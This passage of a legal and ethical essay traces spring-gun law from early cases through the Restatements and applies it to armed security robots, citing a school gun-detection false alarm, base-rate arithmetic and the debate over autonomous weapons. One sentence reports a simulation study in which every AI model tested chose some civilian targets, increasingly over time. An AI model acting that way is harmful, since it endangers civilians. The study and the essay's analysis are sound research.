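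Ordering a thief to stop does not turn the theft into a threat to life. A man who hears "halt" and keeps filling his bag has shown that he is stubborn, and perhaps that he came to steal, but he has not endangered anyone. The *Restatement*'s phrase "even after request" covers him. Finkelstein describes an old common-law rule that allowed an officer or a citizen to shoot any suspected felon who ignored a warning and an order to stop. In *Tennessee v. Garner* the United States Supreme Court limited that power to officers with good reason to believe that the suspect is a danger to others.

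Some people will also fail to hear or understand an order from a loudspeaker in the dark because they are deaf, drunk, very young or do not know the language. Others will assume that the machine is bluffing. Even Alexander, who sets a stricter standard for warnings than any court does, left open whether someone who hears a threat but does not believe it has had fair notice.

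## Doing by device what the owner could not do in person

Under Justice Burrough's maxim in *Bird v Holbrook*, that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly", the legality of a device depends on what its owner could lawfully have done in person. The United States Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United Zinc & Chemical Co. v. Britt* (1922), which Moore quotes in *Katko*. It said that someone who sets a spring gun has expected the trespasser and prepared an injury "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it."

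Under Burrough's principle, every limit on force, including the rule that places life above property, also applies to a gun that fires with nobody operating it.

Section 85 of the *Second Restatement of Torts* turns the principle into a test, the "were he present" rule. A person who protects land or belongings with a device intended or likely to cause death or serious bodily harm is liable to an injured intruder unless the intrusion was in fact one he could lawfully have stopped by inflicting the same harm had he been present.

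Burrough's sentence is too broad as a general statement about law. In *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, Bohlen and Burns (1926) thought it "more than doubtful" that the common law contained any such principle. They pointed to barbed wire, which may cut a harmless trespasser whom the owner could not lawfully have cut by hand. Courts tolerate the wire because it only slightly exceeds the force the owner could use in person, and because owners often have no other practical way to keep people out. A spring gun may kill the same trespasser, which exceeds that force by too much to overlook.

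The principle applies to deadly devices, but it does not determine when deadly force is lawful. Whether a storekeeper may set a spring gun in his shop depends on whether he could lawfully shoot a burglar there himself. Bohlen and Burns found that American courts disagreed about spring guns mainly because they disagreed about when anyone may kill to prevent a felony.

### Geese, shops and cabins

The "were he present" rule therefore permits some shootings and forbids others. William Gilliam set a spring gun in his goose house, and it killed a man named Payne who was trying to get in at night. Gilliam was tried for murder in the Criminal Court of the District of Columbia (*United States v. Gilliam*, dated September 1882 in the printed report). His lawyer argued that an owner may kill anyone committing a felony.

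The judge rejected that argument. The law does not let a man kill someone who insults him, or even humiliates him with a blow, unless his life is in danger, so it could hardly protect his property more than his person. The judge also repeated Burrough's maxim almost word for word. The owner of a spring gun set without notice in an open field or an outlying building would be criminally responsible for a death it caused.

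Gilliam was still acquitted. His goose house stood between thirty-five and sixty feet from the house where his family slept, inside the same outer fence. Under an old doctrine, buildings within the curtilage, the enclosed ground around a home, counted as part of the home. The prosecutor cited an English ruling of 1824 about a hen roost in reply, but the judge told the jury that if the goose house was within the curtilage, breaking into it at night to steal geese was burglary and Gilliam should go free. The acquittal did not require Payne to have threatened the sleeping family, because the law presumed danger once the crime was classed as burglary.

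The judge also let the jury hear that Payne was a known thief. Gilliam had not seen Payne arrive and had formed no belief about him, but Payne's reputation helped show what he had really come to do.

In *Scheuerman v. Scharfenbergh* (1909), the Supreme Court of Alabama extended the permission to shops. A storekeeper had set a gun to shoot burglars, and a burglar it shot sued him and lost. Justice Mayfield reasoned that a man's place of business is his dwelling for this purpose, and that Alabama punished the burglary of a store as severely as the burglary of a home. He added that anyone who sets such a gun must make sure it does not injure people who come lawfully.

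A Washington case had the opposite outcome. In December 1893 Newel Barr left his cabin to spend most of the winter hunting. He moved his best belongings to a neighbour's house, nailed up the door and window, and aimed a spring gun at the doorway. He loaded it with a double charge of powder and shot, topped with a live rifle cartridge. One rainy night two labourers passed the cabin on their way to a construction camp. One of them thought nobody had lived there for a long time and decided to sleep in it. The gun killed him as he tried to open the door.

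In *State v. Barr* (1895), the Washington Supreme Court upheld Barr's conviction for second-degree murder. Chief Justice Hoyt took the view that Nicholas had rejected in *Gray v. Combs*, that people may use deadly means only to prevent a crime punishable by death. Few American crimes still carried that penalty, so the privilege was very narrow. Hoyt called the burglary of an occupied home "another question", because such burglaries often end in the death of someone inside, but Barr's cabin was empty. Even if Barr had some right to defend it with a gun, the jury could infer from the huge charge in the gun that he wanted to kill whoever came rather than merely stop a burglary.

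Twelve years later the same court gave up the capital-crimes test. Julius Marfaudille, a lodger in Seattle, rigged a gun inside his trunk. His landlady came in to make the bed, found the key, opened the trunk out of curiosity and died. The trial judge had approved the view that a person may kill only to prevent a capital crime, and in *State v. Marfaudille* (1907), the Washington Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction for this and other errors. Justice Rudkin restored the older list of violent felonies, including burglary and arson. He explained the list as *Gilliam* had, by the danger to life. (Moore's survey of prosecutions in *Katko* mentions Marfaudille's conviction but not its reversal.)

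None of this gave Marfaudille a right to kill an inquisitive landlady. Rudkin approved the instruction that Marfaudille had no more right to kill her by indirect means than in person. The two Washington decisions disagree about which crimes justify killing, but under both, an owner may not use a device to kill someone he could not lawfully kill in person.

Bohlen and Burns reported in 1926 that most actual decisions still protected the setter if breaking into the building was a felony. They preferred to confine the privilege to occupied dwellings. They argued that calling a break-in at an empty house a felony cannot change the fact that only property is at stake.

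### The owner who was not there

The words "were he present" can mislead. If we imagine the owner inside the empty house when an armed burglar arrives, the burglar now has someone he might kill, and the shooting begins to look like self-defence. The rule would then allow a device to use deadly force to protect an imaginary occupant.

Ceballos relied on *Nakashima v. Takase*, which made this reading attractive. In that case, a café owner who expected a burglary returned after dark and hid inside. Two men broke in to steal, and he shot one dead without warning. A California court held that the killing was justified. Ceballos could fairly ask why the law would have allowed him to hide in his garage with a pistol but not to leave one set to fire in his absence.

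Burke replied that the café, unlike the garage, had someone in it besides the burglars. He also explained that "were he present" is only a roundabout way of saying that a person may do indirectly what he may do directly, and does not require a court to suppose that the owner was really there. Other judges used wording that suggests the opposite. According to the dissent in *State v. Plumlee*, a 1933 Louisiana case, the majority asked whether the owner would have been justified had he been "personally present in the building to be protected".

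Burke's reading fits the purpose of the privilege, since there is no life to save in an empty garage. Uncomfortably, it also lets an owner acquire a right to kill by going to the building and putting himself in danger. But an owner who waits there shares the risk and can still let the burglar go.

Burke's reading alone does not protect every burglar of an empty house. Under § 143(2) of the *Second Restatement*, a person could use deadly force if he reasonably believed that nothing else would prevent a felony that involved breaking into a dwelling, even if nobody was home. An owner across the road could therefore shoot a burglar breaking into his empty house, so a device could do the same. Burke avoided this result only by rejecting § 143(2) as well.

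### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Suppose a householder wakes at night, finds a stranger in the hall holding what looks like a gun, and shoots him. The stranger turns out to be a drunken neighbour with a torch. The law excuses the householder if he honestly and reasonably believed that his life was in danger. Bohlen and Burns say that an owner is also protected if he employs a guard who makes an honest mistake of this kind.

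A reasonable mistake does not protect the setter. A comment to § 85, which Burke quotes, denies that protection even where the intruder's conduct would have given the owner, if present, good reason to believe he was entitled to kill. The setter is liable unless the intruder actually endangered the occupants or had come to commit one of certain serious crimes. If the drunken neighbour walks into a tripwire, the setter is therefore liable, even if an owner who was there would reasonably have taken the neighbour for a murderer.

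Bohlen and Burns cite *Grant v. Hass* (1903), a Texas decision on spring guns. The Texas code allowed people to kill to prevent theft at night, so a farmer could lawfully shoot a man stealing his melons. If he set spring guns in the melon patch instead, he took the risk that the person who tripped one was not a thief, and he would owe damages to a trespasser who had no criminal purpose.

It is not obvious why the owner should be excused when a guard shoots someone by mistake but not when a spring gun does. *Spring Guns*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, describes advocates who called the device the householder's "agent" and said that the means of defence should not matter. They could point to old or infirm residents, who may be unable to confront a burglar and so benefit most from a device that stops him at the door.

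The Supreme Court of South Carolina considered a spring-gun killing in *State v. Green* (1921). Green was away in Charleston when his gun killed an unarmed man who had broken into his vacant house, possibly out of curiosity. Chief Justice Gary explained that self-defence has two requirements. The circumstances must be alarming enough to make a person of ordinary firmness believe that he is in danger, and the accused must have believed it himself. Green could not meet the second requirement because he was absent and had no belief about the man when the gun fired.

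Bohlen and Burns admitted that the distinction looks strange at first but defended it. They argued that requiring actual belief protects harmless people, because someone on the spot may realize that a suspicious-looking person is harmless. An owner who realizes this has no excuse to shoot, even if a more nervous person would have been fooled.

Another reason to treat the two differently is that a person who sets a trap gun has time to deliberate. The law excuses the householder who confronts an intruder partly because he must choose in a second or two between shooting and perhaps being killed. Ceballos wired his pistol two days before the boys came back, and Barr loaded his gun before a trip that he expected to last for months. Both had time to consider who else might open the door and to install a better lock.

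An owner who is present may shoot a burglar only if nothing milder will stop him, and a judge in Missouri remarked in *State v. Beckham* that a jury might see no need to kill a burglar before he had even entered. Bohlen and Burns would be more lenient with a setter whose gun hits a real burglar in an occupied house. They argued that a spring gun cannot try a lesser measure first, so the stricter standard would make it useless to the family. Under their rule, the setter would still bear the risk of hitting the wrong person, but he would not be liable to a burglar merely because a shout would have been enough.

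Bohlen and Burns also wondered whether a setter should bear the whole risk of error when his family is asleep inside. They compared him with a man who fires carefully at a murderous attacker and hits a bystander who suddenly appears. The law usually excuses that man. They saw "room to argue" that a setter deserves the same treatment if he arms his gun only at hours when innocent visitors are very unlikely. They found no decision or judicial remark supporting this argument and expected courts to apply the strict rule to occupied homes too.

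The comparison is weaker than it looks. The man in the street faces a real attack, and the bystander is harmed because of it. When a firefighter trips a wire in a bedroom corridor, there is usually no attacker, so the firefighter is harmed even though the householder's family was in no danger from one.

### The objection from luck

Two neighbours might set identical spring guns for the same reason and with the same knowledge. If one gun hits a man who has come to murder the family and the other hits a firefighter, then under the "were he present" rule the first neighbour has done nothing unlawful, while the second may be guilty of a serious crime, even though neither had any control over who came.

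This is why Burke refused to adopt the rule in criminal cases. He quoted the drafters of the Model Penal Code, who wrote that the rule "does not prescribe a workable standard of conduct" because "liability depends upon fortuitous results." People should be able to tell from a criminal prohibition what they may do before they do it. Under § 85, someone who sets a gun can't know in advance whether it will prove lawful, because that depends on whom it happens to shoot.

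Criminal law already lets luck affect how severely people are punished, but in the spring-gun cases luck would decide whether they were guilty at all. Someone who shoots at a rival and misses usually gets a lighter sentence than someone who hits, but both have committed a serious crime whether or not the shot hits. Two owners who set spring guns could act identically, and luck would make only one of them a criminal.

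Legislators can keep liability from depending on luck by punishing the act of setting the gun, as Parliament did in 1827. The Model Penal Code denies its defence-of-property justification to any device designed to kill or seriously injure, or known to create a substantial risk of doing so. Burke's ruling stopped setters from using luck as a defence, but whether they ended up in court could still depend on it. California had a statute against setting any loaded trap gun, but it was in the Fish and Game Code, and Burke thought the legislature might have had only wildlife in mind. Ceballos's crime was assault, and if the boys had never returned, prosecutors would probably have had no assault to charge.

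Burke limited his objection to criminal law, adding "whatever may be thought in torts". The limit makes sense because once a gun has maimed a firefighter, somebody must bear the loss, usually either the firefighter or the setter. The setter chose the device and hoped to gain from it, so a court can make him pay without calling him wicked. Luck also affects liability in ordinary tort cases, since a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody owes no damages. And § 85 does give the setter a usable instruction if he reads it as a price, namely that he may set the gun if he is prepared to pay for every mistaken shooting.

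Damages are least adequate when a spring gun kills someone. The Supreme Court of South Carolina quoted an Alabama opinion, *Simpson v. State*, which observed that loss of property can be compensated but loss of life cannot. Many people who set these guns could not pay large damages anyway. Liability therefore protects firefighters only to the extent that fear of a lawsuit persuades owners not to set the guns.

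### The third Restatement

The tort rule has since moved closer to Burke's position. The American Law Institute's *Defense of Actor's Interest in Possession of Land and Personal Property*, a 2020 draft for the third *Restatement*, gives mechanical devices a section of their own, § 31. An owner may injure intruders with a device to protect property only on four conditions:

- That type of device is reasonably necessary to protect the property.
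- The particular device is reasonably proportionate to the value of the interest at stake.
- Owners customarily use such a device, or this owner takes reasonable care to make it known to probable intruders.
- The owner does not intend serious bodily harm, and the device is not likely to cause it.

The last condition has no exception for an intruder whom the owner could have shot in person. The third *Restatement* thus keeps the ban on deadly devices in § 85 but drops the permission that came with it where the purpose is to protect property. Members of the American Law Institute approved a later draft containing § 31 in 2021, and the Institute allows lawyers to cite that draft as its position until the official text appears.

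A setter whose gun hit a murderer could still argue that he was defending his family rather than his land. The draft deals with deadly self-defence and the prevention of crime in separate sections, and § 31 does not settle whether a device can satisfy them. The setter would then face the same problem as in *Green*, because he would have to show what he believed about a person he never saw.

### Four intruders compared

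The table applies the rules to four cases. In the second column the owner is present and fires the shot, while in the other two a spring gun fires in his absence. "Tort rule" refers to § 85 because the third *Restatement* would withdraw the privilege from any deadly device that protects property.

| Intruder | Owner shoots in person | Device shoots: tort rule | Device shoots: Burke's approach in criminal law |
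|---|---|---|---|
| Thief in an empty house | Unlawful if the thief threatens nobody; some courts allow it against any burglar | Setter liable in *Katko*; unsettled where the theft is also burglary of a dwelling | No justification |
| Firefighter | Excused if the owner honestly and reasonably took her for a dangerous intruder | Setter liable, however reasonable the mistake would have been | No justification |
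| Armed attacker while the family sleeps | Lawful if necessary | Setter not liable | Unsettled: Burke refused the rule in criminal cases, but nobody was at home in the case before him |
| Armed burglar in an empty house | Lawful if the owner, having come home, reasonably fears for his life | Unsettled: lawful if burglary alone is enough, unlawful if someone inside must be in danger | No justification |

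Whether a burglar is armed matters far more to the owner's right to shoot in person than to his right to use a spring gun. An owner who comes home to an armed burglar is in danger and may shoot, although he could not have shot an unarmed thief who threatened nobody. If the owner stays away, the burglar's pistol endangers no one, and the spring gun protects only property.

The difference between the columns is greatest for the firefighter. In the nearest real case, *Pierce v. Commonwealth* (1923), a spring gun killed a policeman at a Virginia shoe-repair shop. Pierce, who had set the gun, received fifteen years for second-degree murder. He argued that he was guilty of involuntary manslaughter at most, which carried a maximum of five years, but the Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the murder verdict. Had Pierce been in the shop and reasonably mistaken the officer for an armed robber, he might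 have had a complete defence.

### A machine that fires only when its owner could

*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, a law column, uses *Katko* to examine whether an owner may use robots to injure or kill thieves. Under the "were he present" rule, such a robot is no different from the Brineys' shotgun. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot Katko themselves for taking fruit jars, so they could not lawfully have had a robot do it.

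A robot that ignored thieves and firefighters, and fired only at a person about to kill someone in the house, would be a harder case. Its owner could lawfully have fired that shot himself, so under § 85 he would not be liable to the attacker. If the robot never made a mistake, the objection from luck would also be much weaker, because the lawfulness of the shot would no longer depend on who happened to open the door.

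But an owner's right to fire depends on appearances as well as facts. He may shoot a man who reasonably seems to be raising a pistol, even if the object turns out to be a telephone. A robot built to fire whenever its owner lawfully could would shoot that man too, and the owner would be liable for a mistake that the law would have excused had he made it himself. To protect its owner from liability under § 85, the robot would have to wait until the danger was certain, and it might then fire too late to save anyone. So a robot as accurate as a careful human guard would still leave its owner with more liability than the guard would.

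Courts would have to decide whether to treat the robot as a guard or as a gun. The reasoning in *Green* favours treating it as a gun, since no human being looked at the person who was shot and believed he was dangerous. But the robot, unlike a tripwire, would have classified that person before firing. If its classification was reasonable but wrong, courts would have to decide whether the owner should have the same excuse as if a guard had made the mistake, or whether that excuse requires a human being who actually held the belief.

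## Judgment at the moment force is used

In *Ceballos*, Burke declined to let people who set spring guns rely on the "were he present" rule in criminal cases, partly because an owner who is there may realize that he does not need deadly force. Burke wrote that "deadly mechanical devices are without mercy or discretion," then quoted *State v. Plumlee* (1933), in which Justice Odom of Louisiana called spring guns "silent instrumentalities of death" that strike innocent people and criminals alike.

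Chief Justice Brickell used the words about mercy before *Plumlee*, in the 1877 Alabama case *Simpson v. State*. A spring gun had wounded Michael Ford, and Simpson's lawyer argued that nothing else could stop unknown people from trespassing at night. Brickell compared the gun with an armed owner hiding in the dark. The owner would hold his fire if a child or a madman wandered in, and he could "graduate his violence to the character of the trespass," while a spring gun responds only to touch.

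### What a person on the spot can do

"Mercy" and "discretion" cover several abilities, and a guard or a machine may have some of them without the others:

- **Identify:** see who is there, and tell a firefighter from a burglar.
- **Judge the threat:** decide whether this person is about to hurt anyone. A known thief may be harmless, and a member of the family may be holding a knife.
- **Warn:** tell the person to stop or leave while he still can.
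- **Use less force:** shout, lock a door or hold someone down instead of shooting.
- **Stop:** break off when the danger ends or the mistake becomes obvious.
- **Spare:** decline to shoot someone whom the law would allow you to shoot.

The victims in the leading cases needed different things from this list. Irvine Pierce kept a small store and shoe-repair shop in Danville, Virginia. After years of trouble with burglars, he rigged a gun aimed at the street door. He knew that policemen checked every night that the door was locked. At about three one morning, an officer named Jones pushed it with his foot, and the gun shot him in the chest. Anyone standing in the shop with a lamp would probably have recognized him.

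Pierce testified that he had nailed a wooden catch inside the door so that if he forgot the gun and came in that way, the resistance would remind him. He did not tell the police about the gun. The Supreme Court of Virginia held that he had a duty to warn them and that a jury could treat his silence as reckless enough for murder. But it reversed his conviction and ordered a new trial because the jurors had inspected the shop without him.

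Identification might not have been enough to save Audrey Windsor, who was about seventeen. R. F. Beckham had rigged a shotgun to the back window of his chili stand in Joplin, Missouri. On the morning of 10 May 1923, Windsor lay dead outside the window, shot in the face. He had eaten lunch at the stand the day before, and Beckham recognized him. He may have been breaking in, but the stand held only about six dollars' worth of goods. Nothing suggested that he had a weapon, or even a pocket knife. He needed someone there to see that an unarmed boy outside a window threatened nobody, or just to shout at him.

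In *State v. Beckham* (1924), Commissioner Railey wrote that nobody could expect a mechanical trap to hold back unnecessary force, since it "would kill all alike". The jury had convicted Beckham of manslaughter and given him six months in jail, apparently because they believed he had meant only to scare people. The Missouri court upheld the conviction.

In *Plumlee*, the gun probably hit its intended target. Thieves had stolen all but eleven of Randolph Plumlee's eighty-five chickens, so he set a gun in his barn to kill the next thief, and it killed a man at the henroost at night. Knowing that the man was a thief would not have excused Plumlee. Odom stressed the lack of a warning. An owner who is present must tell a thief to stop before doing anything else, which a hidden gun cannot do.

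A person who is present may not use these abilities. The café owner in *Nakashima v. Takase* shot from hiding without a word, and in another case Burke discussed, a watchman killed one of the boys who had come to steal petrol at a mine. Brickell accepted this too, since he thought an owner who ambushed a trespasser was no better than one who set a gun. A person's presence gives the intruder a chance of better treatment, but that chance varies with the person.

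### What a machine with cameras could do

A security robot can warn people, and it can use less force if its owner equips it to lock doors, switch on floodlights and call the police. Stopping after it has decided to act is harder but possible. The robot has to keep monitoring the person, and its designers have to let new information cancel the decision until the last moment.

Designers could also write rules that spare people, such as one forbidding the machine to shoot anyone who has dropped a weapon or looks like a child. The two sides of the dispute over autonomous weapons disagree about whether such a rule amounts to mercy.

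The remaining tasks, identifying people and judging threats, depend on how well the machine recognizes what is in front of it. Much of the evidence concerns the narrower task of finding guns in camera footage. A gun is poor evidence of a threat in some of the places where judging threats matters most. A perfect gun detector in Pierce's shop would have flagged Officer Jones if he was carrying his revolver, but not an unarmed burglar.

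### The Baltimore County alert

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a system that searches pictures from thousands of security cameras for objects that look like firearms. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside the school with friends and a bag of crisps for a lift home after football practice. At 7:04 p.m. the software flagged a possible gun. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the company's monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on.

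Within two minutes, the district's safety staff and a police representative had also looked at the alert and cancelled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). But at 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, and police drew their guns on the students.

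Four of the students sued in November 2026, alleging that officers also made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. In their complaint, they accuse officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). They also allege that the software had estimated the probability of a gun at 90%.

Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the bag, according to the Baltimore Banner. He was holding an object near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The principal had watched the video on a phone and enlarged the image, which the investigators said could make a user overlook the cancellation message.

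Two trained reviewers and a police representative corrected the software's mistake in about two minutes, but another person then undid the correction. The officers arrived believing they might face a gunman, but they could come closer, look at what Allen was holding and put their weapons away. If the camera had been connected to a gun instead of a phone, the software's mistake could have killed him before anyone opened the alert.

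The inspector general also found no bias in the software, because it detects objects and does not use race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and asks whether the principal would have raised the alarm about white students. The finding does not fully resolve his concern, because software that never receives a person's race may still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Only a comparison of its error rates across groups would show whether it does.

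Less than three weeks later, on 7 November, another alert led officers to search Parkville High School in the same county. They found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

### Measured error rates

According to the inspector general's figures, monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that Omnilert's software first flagged in the county. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit says that more than 99% of the alerts were false, but Matthews explains that the figures do not show this, because some of the alerts that did not require a call involved replica guns or other objects worth checking.

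If both percentages describe the same stream of alerts, then for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required the police. Such a low rate is tolerable for a system that asks someone to look at a picture. The percentages don't measure how many guns the system missed. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges in another lawsuit that Omnilert was running and failed to detect the killer's handgun. No court has ruled on the claim.

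Laboratory tests measure how many weapons a detector misses. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector that its developers tested on 2,191 new images. Its precision was 94.3%, meaning about 94 of every 100 objects it flagged were weapons. Its recall was 90.2%, so it missed nearly one weapon in ten.

The detector's precision would be lower in a school corridor, where almost nobody carries a gun. About four in five of the test images contained a weapon, and only 444 did not. The corridor would have far fewer weapons to detect, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The developers reduce false alarms by requiring a detection to persist over several frames. This should help with a brief reflection, but less with a phone held steadily like a pistol.

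General-purpose AI models can answer questions about a scene as well as find objects in it, but their results can differ widely. *VESSI* (2026) compared several on surveillance videos. On average, InstructBLIP reported a detection in 83% of frames and Qwen2.5-VL in only 16%. The researchers note that the models with the most detections may also raise more false alarms. If an owner connected a gun to a model's output, the choice of model could largely determine how many people were shot.

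Other tests give language models a written description of the situation, so the models don't have to perceive it themselves. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked twenty models questions about military rules, including when troops may open fire, and their average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. Applying such rules is harder than knowing them, and *WARBENCH* (2026) found that models made their best decisions in conventional wars between states and did worse where fighters wore no uniforms or civilians crowded the area. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), every model tested chose some civilian targets, and did so more often as the simulation went on.

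Many of the models in these tests are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The pattern in *WARBENCH* may still hold for newer models. Spring guns did their worst damage in ambiguous cases, such as when an officer opened a door at three in the morning or a boy stood at a window.

### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

Consider an illustrative building that 10,000 people enter, 10 of whom threaten someone's life. A detector is right 99% of the time about dangerous people and 99% of the time about harmless ones. On average it would sort them like this:

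| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The detector flags about 110 people, and only about 10 of them are dangerous. Its error rate is low, but it screens so many harmless people that it wrongly flags about 100 of them. A gun that fires at everyone flagged shoots those 100 people, while a guard can check each alert first and will still catch nearly every attacker.

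The result depends on where the owner puts the machine. If one visitor in ten were dangerous, the same detector would flag 1,080 people out of 10,000, and 990 of them, or about 92%, would be real threats. Few buildings outside a war zone have such a high share of dangerous visitors. In the original building, the detector would have to correctly identify roughly 99.99% of harmless people for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

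A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Another detector of the same quality, applied only to the 110 people already flagged, would leave about 11 flagged, of whom 10 were dangerous. But two programs that analyze the same picture tend to make the same mistake. Whatever made Allen's hand look like a gun in one frame was probably still there in the next.

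A single accuracy figure can also mislead. A program that called everybody harmless would be right about 99.9% of the people in this building and would never stop an attack. An owner has to decide how many wrongful shootings to accept for each attack prevented. That is a judgment about the value of lives, which he cannot settle by testing the software. Even when the program correctly flags an attacker, shooting may be unnecessary, since a locked door might stop the attack.

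### How people do at the same task

A human guard who was right 99% of the time would also wrongly suspect about 100 people. But she would usually respond by asking a question or looking more closely, whereas a spring gun can only fire. A fair comparison should therefore include everything the guard and the machine each do before shooting.

People under pressure can misjudge a threat. In 1999 four New York police officers fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man, after mistaking his wallet for a gun. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues had people play a video game in which they had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding guns or harmless objects. The players mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

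Machines do not necessarily repeat that error. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven language models pairs of emergency calls that differed only in whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man. In three of five scenarios, the description made no clear difference to how urgent the models rated the call. In the other two, it shifted the ratings in opposite directions, and in the most racially loaded scenario, most of the models that changed their rating made it less urgent. The models were rating transcripts, not deciding whether to shoot, so the study shows only that the human bias is not inevitable in a machine.

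Machines can also monitor more places at once than people can. Nobody could watch all of Baltimore County's cameras, and a guard who tried would soon stop paying attention. But a fault in widely used software can appear everywhere on the same day, whereas a guard's bad habits affect only one building. To find out which is safer, researchers would have to send the same visitors past armed guards and armed machines, in trials that put nobody's life at risk, and count each group's wrongful shots and missed attackers.

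### Arkin's case for machines that judge better than soldiers

If the objection to spring guns was that they could not tell people apart or hold back, it should no longer apply once a machine can do both well enough. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument of this kind, about war, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He thought robots could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than human soldiers, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly.

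Arkin's main reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to confirm that a figure in a doorway is armed may be killed, so he has good reason to shoot early. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so its designers can make it wait. A robot also has no fear or anger to distort its judgment and no desire to avenge dead friends. Arkin pointed to a United States Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would block any attack that broke its programmed rules.

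Justice Land's dissent in *Plumlee* shows why this argument could appeal to property owners as well as armies. Land imagined gangsters with submachine guns breaking into a New Orleans warehouse, where they would kill the watchman on the spot if he fired. Land concluded that owners needed spring guns because the law gave honest people no safe way to defend their buildings in person. Arkin's robot would improve on the spring gun because it could take the watchman's place, order the gangsters to drop their weapons, and hold its fire until they shot at it.

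In an empty warehouse, though, a robot has much less justification for shooting than a watchman does. The watchman may fire because the gangsters might kill him, but if they can destroy only a machine, they threaten only property. Arkin's argument is strongest when the robot is protecting a person in danger.

The best reply to Arkin is that a robot could be as accurate as he claims and still shoot someone whom a person might have spared. Suppose a robot correctly identifies a man with a knife advancing on a householder, and the law allows a shot. A person in the robot's place might see the man hesitate and give him another second. Programmers could add a rule that allows for hesitation, but they would be deciding in advance about everyone who fits a description, and the robot would not spare a man for reasons they had not foreseen.

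Arkin could answer that the man with the knife cares most about surviving. Frightened people rarely wait the extra second, and a machine could wait every time. The reply to Arkin therefore leaves open whether machines would spare fewer people. It shows that a low error rate does not measure how many they would spare, because all of these people were correct targets.

### Heyns and Asaro on human decision

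For Christof Heyns and Peter Asaro, no improvement in accuracy would be enough. Heyns, a South African lawyer, reported on lethal robots to the Human Rights Council in 2013 as the United Nations' special rapporteur on unlawful killings. He discussed practical worries about error, but he also asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill is wrong in itself. If it is, he argued, no amount of technical skill could justify it. A machine that selects a person by matching sensor data to a target description treats him as an object, and he has nobody to appeal to.

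In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Asaro reached a similar conclusion from the nature of law. He compared the decision to kill with a trial, where a correct verdict is not enough and a person must consider the evidence, interpret the rules and take the decision as their own. We would not let a machine sentence people to death merely because it had a better record than a jury. Asaro argued that killing someone without a trial requires human deliberation at least as much.

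Their opponents can point to the victims of human error. Suppose that human guards wrongly kill ten people a year and machines would wrongly kill two. Insisting on human guards would then mean accepting eight more deaths, and those eight people had dignity too. Their families would take little comfort in knowing that a human had made the mistake. Many human killings also involve no real attention to the victim. The café owner who fired from hiding did not consider the burglar as an individual, and neither does a gunner who shells a map reference.

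Defenders of the dignity argument can say that such killings are also wrong, or at least that a human being could have done better. That is a reasonable answer about the café, but it is much less persuasive when only a machine can save a child from a murderer, because a strict rule would then protect the murderer's dignity and let the child die. The dignity argument is strongest where a person could make the decision in time and the owner leaves it to a machine because that is cheaper, as Pierce and Beckham did.

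### Which view the judges' words support

The judges objected mostly to how crude the trigger was. Burke's point that an owner might realize he does not need to shoot is about avoiding unnecessary deaths. Railey complained that a trap kills everyone alike, Odom that it gives no warning, and Brickell that it responds only to touch. A machine that could recognize people, warn them and hold back might answer each of these complaints. None of the four judges wrote that a human decision would matter even if it made no difference to who was shot.

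Brickell also allowed some traps that had no more judgment than a spring gun. Setting a device that merely alarmed a trespasser, or held him until someone came, might be no offence. So he objected to a mechanism acting on people without discretion only when it could kill or maim them. Heyns and Asaro could accept that limit, since they also care chiefly about killing, but Brickell based it on the value of life and limb and did not suggest that a machine insults the person it shoots.

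The word "mercy" gives Heyns and Asaro better support. Earlier in the same opinion, Brickell noted that even when the law permitted a death sentence, jurors could reduce it to imprisonment "in their mercy and discretion." These prisoners were guilty, so the jurors were not correcting a mistake. An owner whose spring gun killed a trespasser had denied him the chance of mercy that a convicted murderer had. Lord Suffield made the same point in 1825 when he remarked that a man with his finger on the trigger "might still relent."

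Asaro's comparison with a trial is therefore close to Brickell's own, although Brickell never had to consider a machine that could tell a child from a thief. His main ground was that no owner may kill over a mere trespass, whatever means he uses, and the passage on mercy only strengthened it. As the judges worded it, a deadly device must be able to withhold force, even from people it has correctly identified. They did not settle whether a rule written in advance could meet that requirement or whether a person who is free to relent must be watching.

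## Who answers for what the device does

When a spring gun goes off, nobody decides at that moment to shoot. Courts still had little difficulty deciding who was responsible, because they looked to whoever had loaded the gun and left it there. Some philosophers and campaigners doubt that the people who built an autonomous weapon system and switched it on can be held responsible in the same way for what it does.

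### The setter as the person who fired

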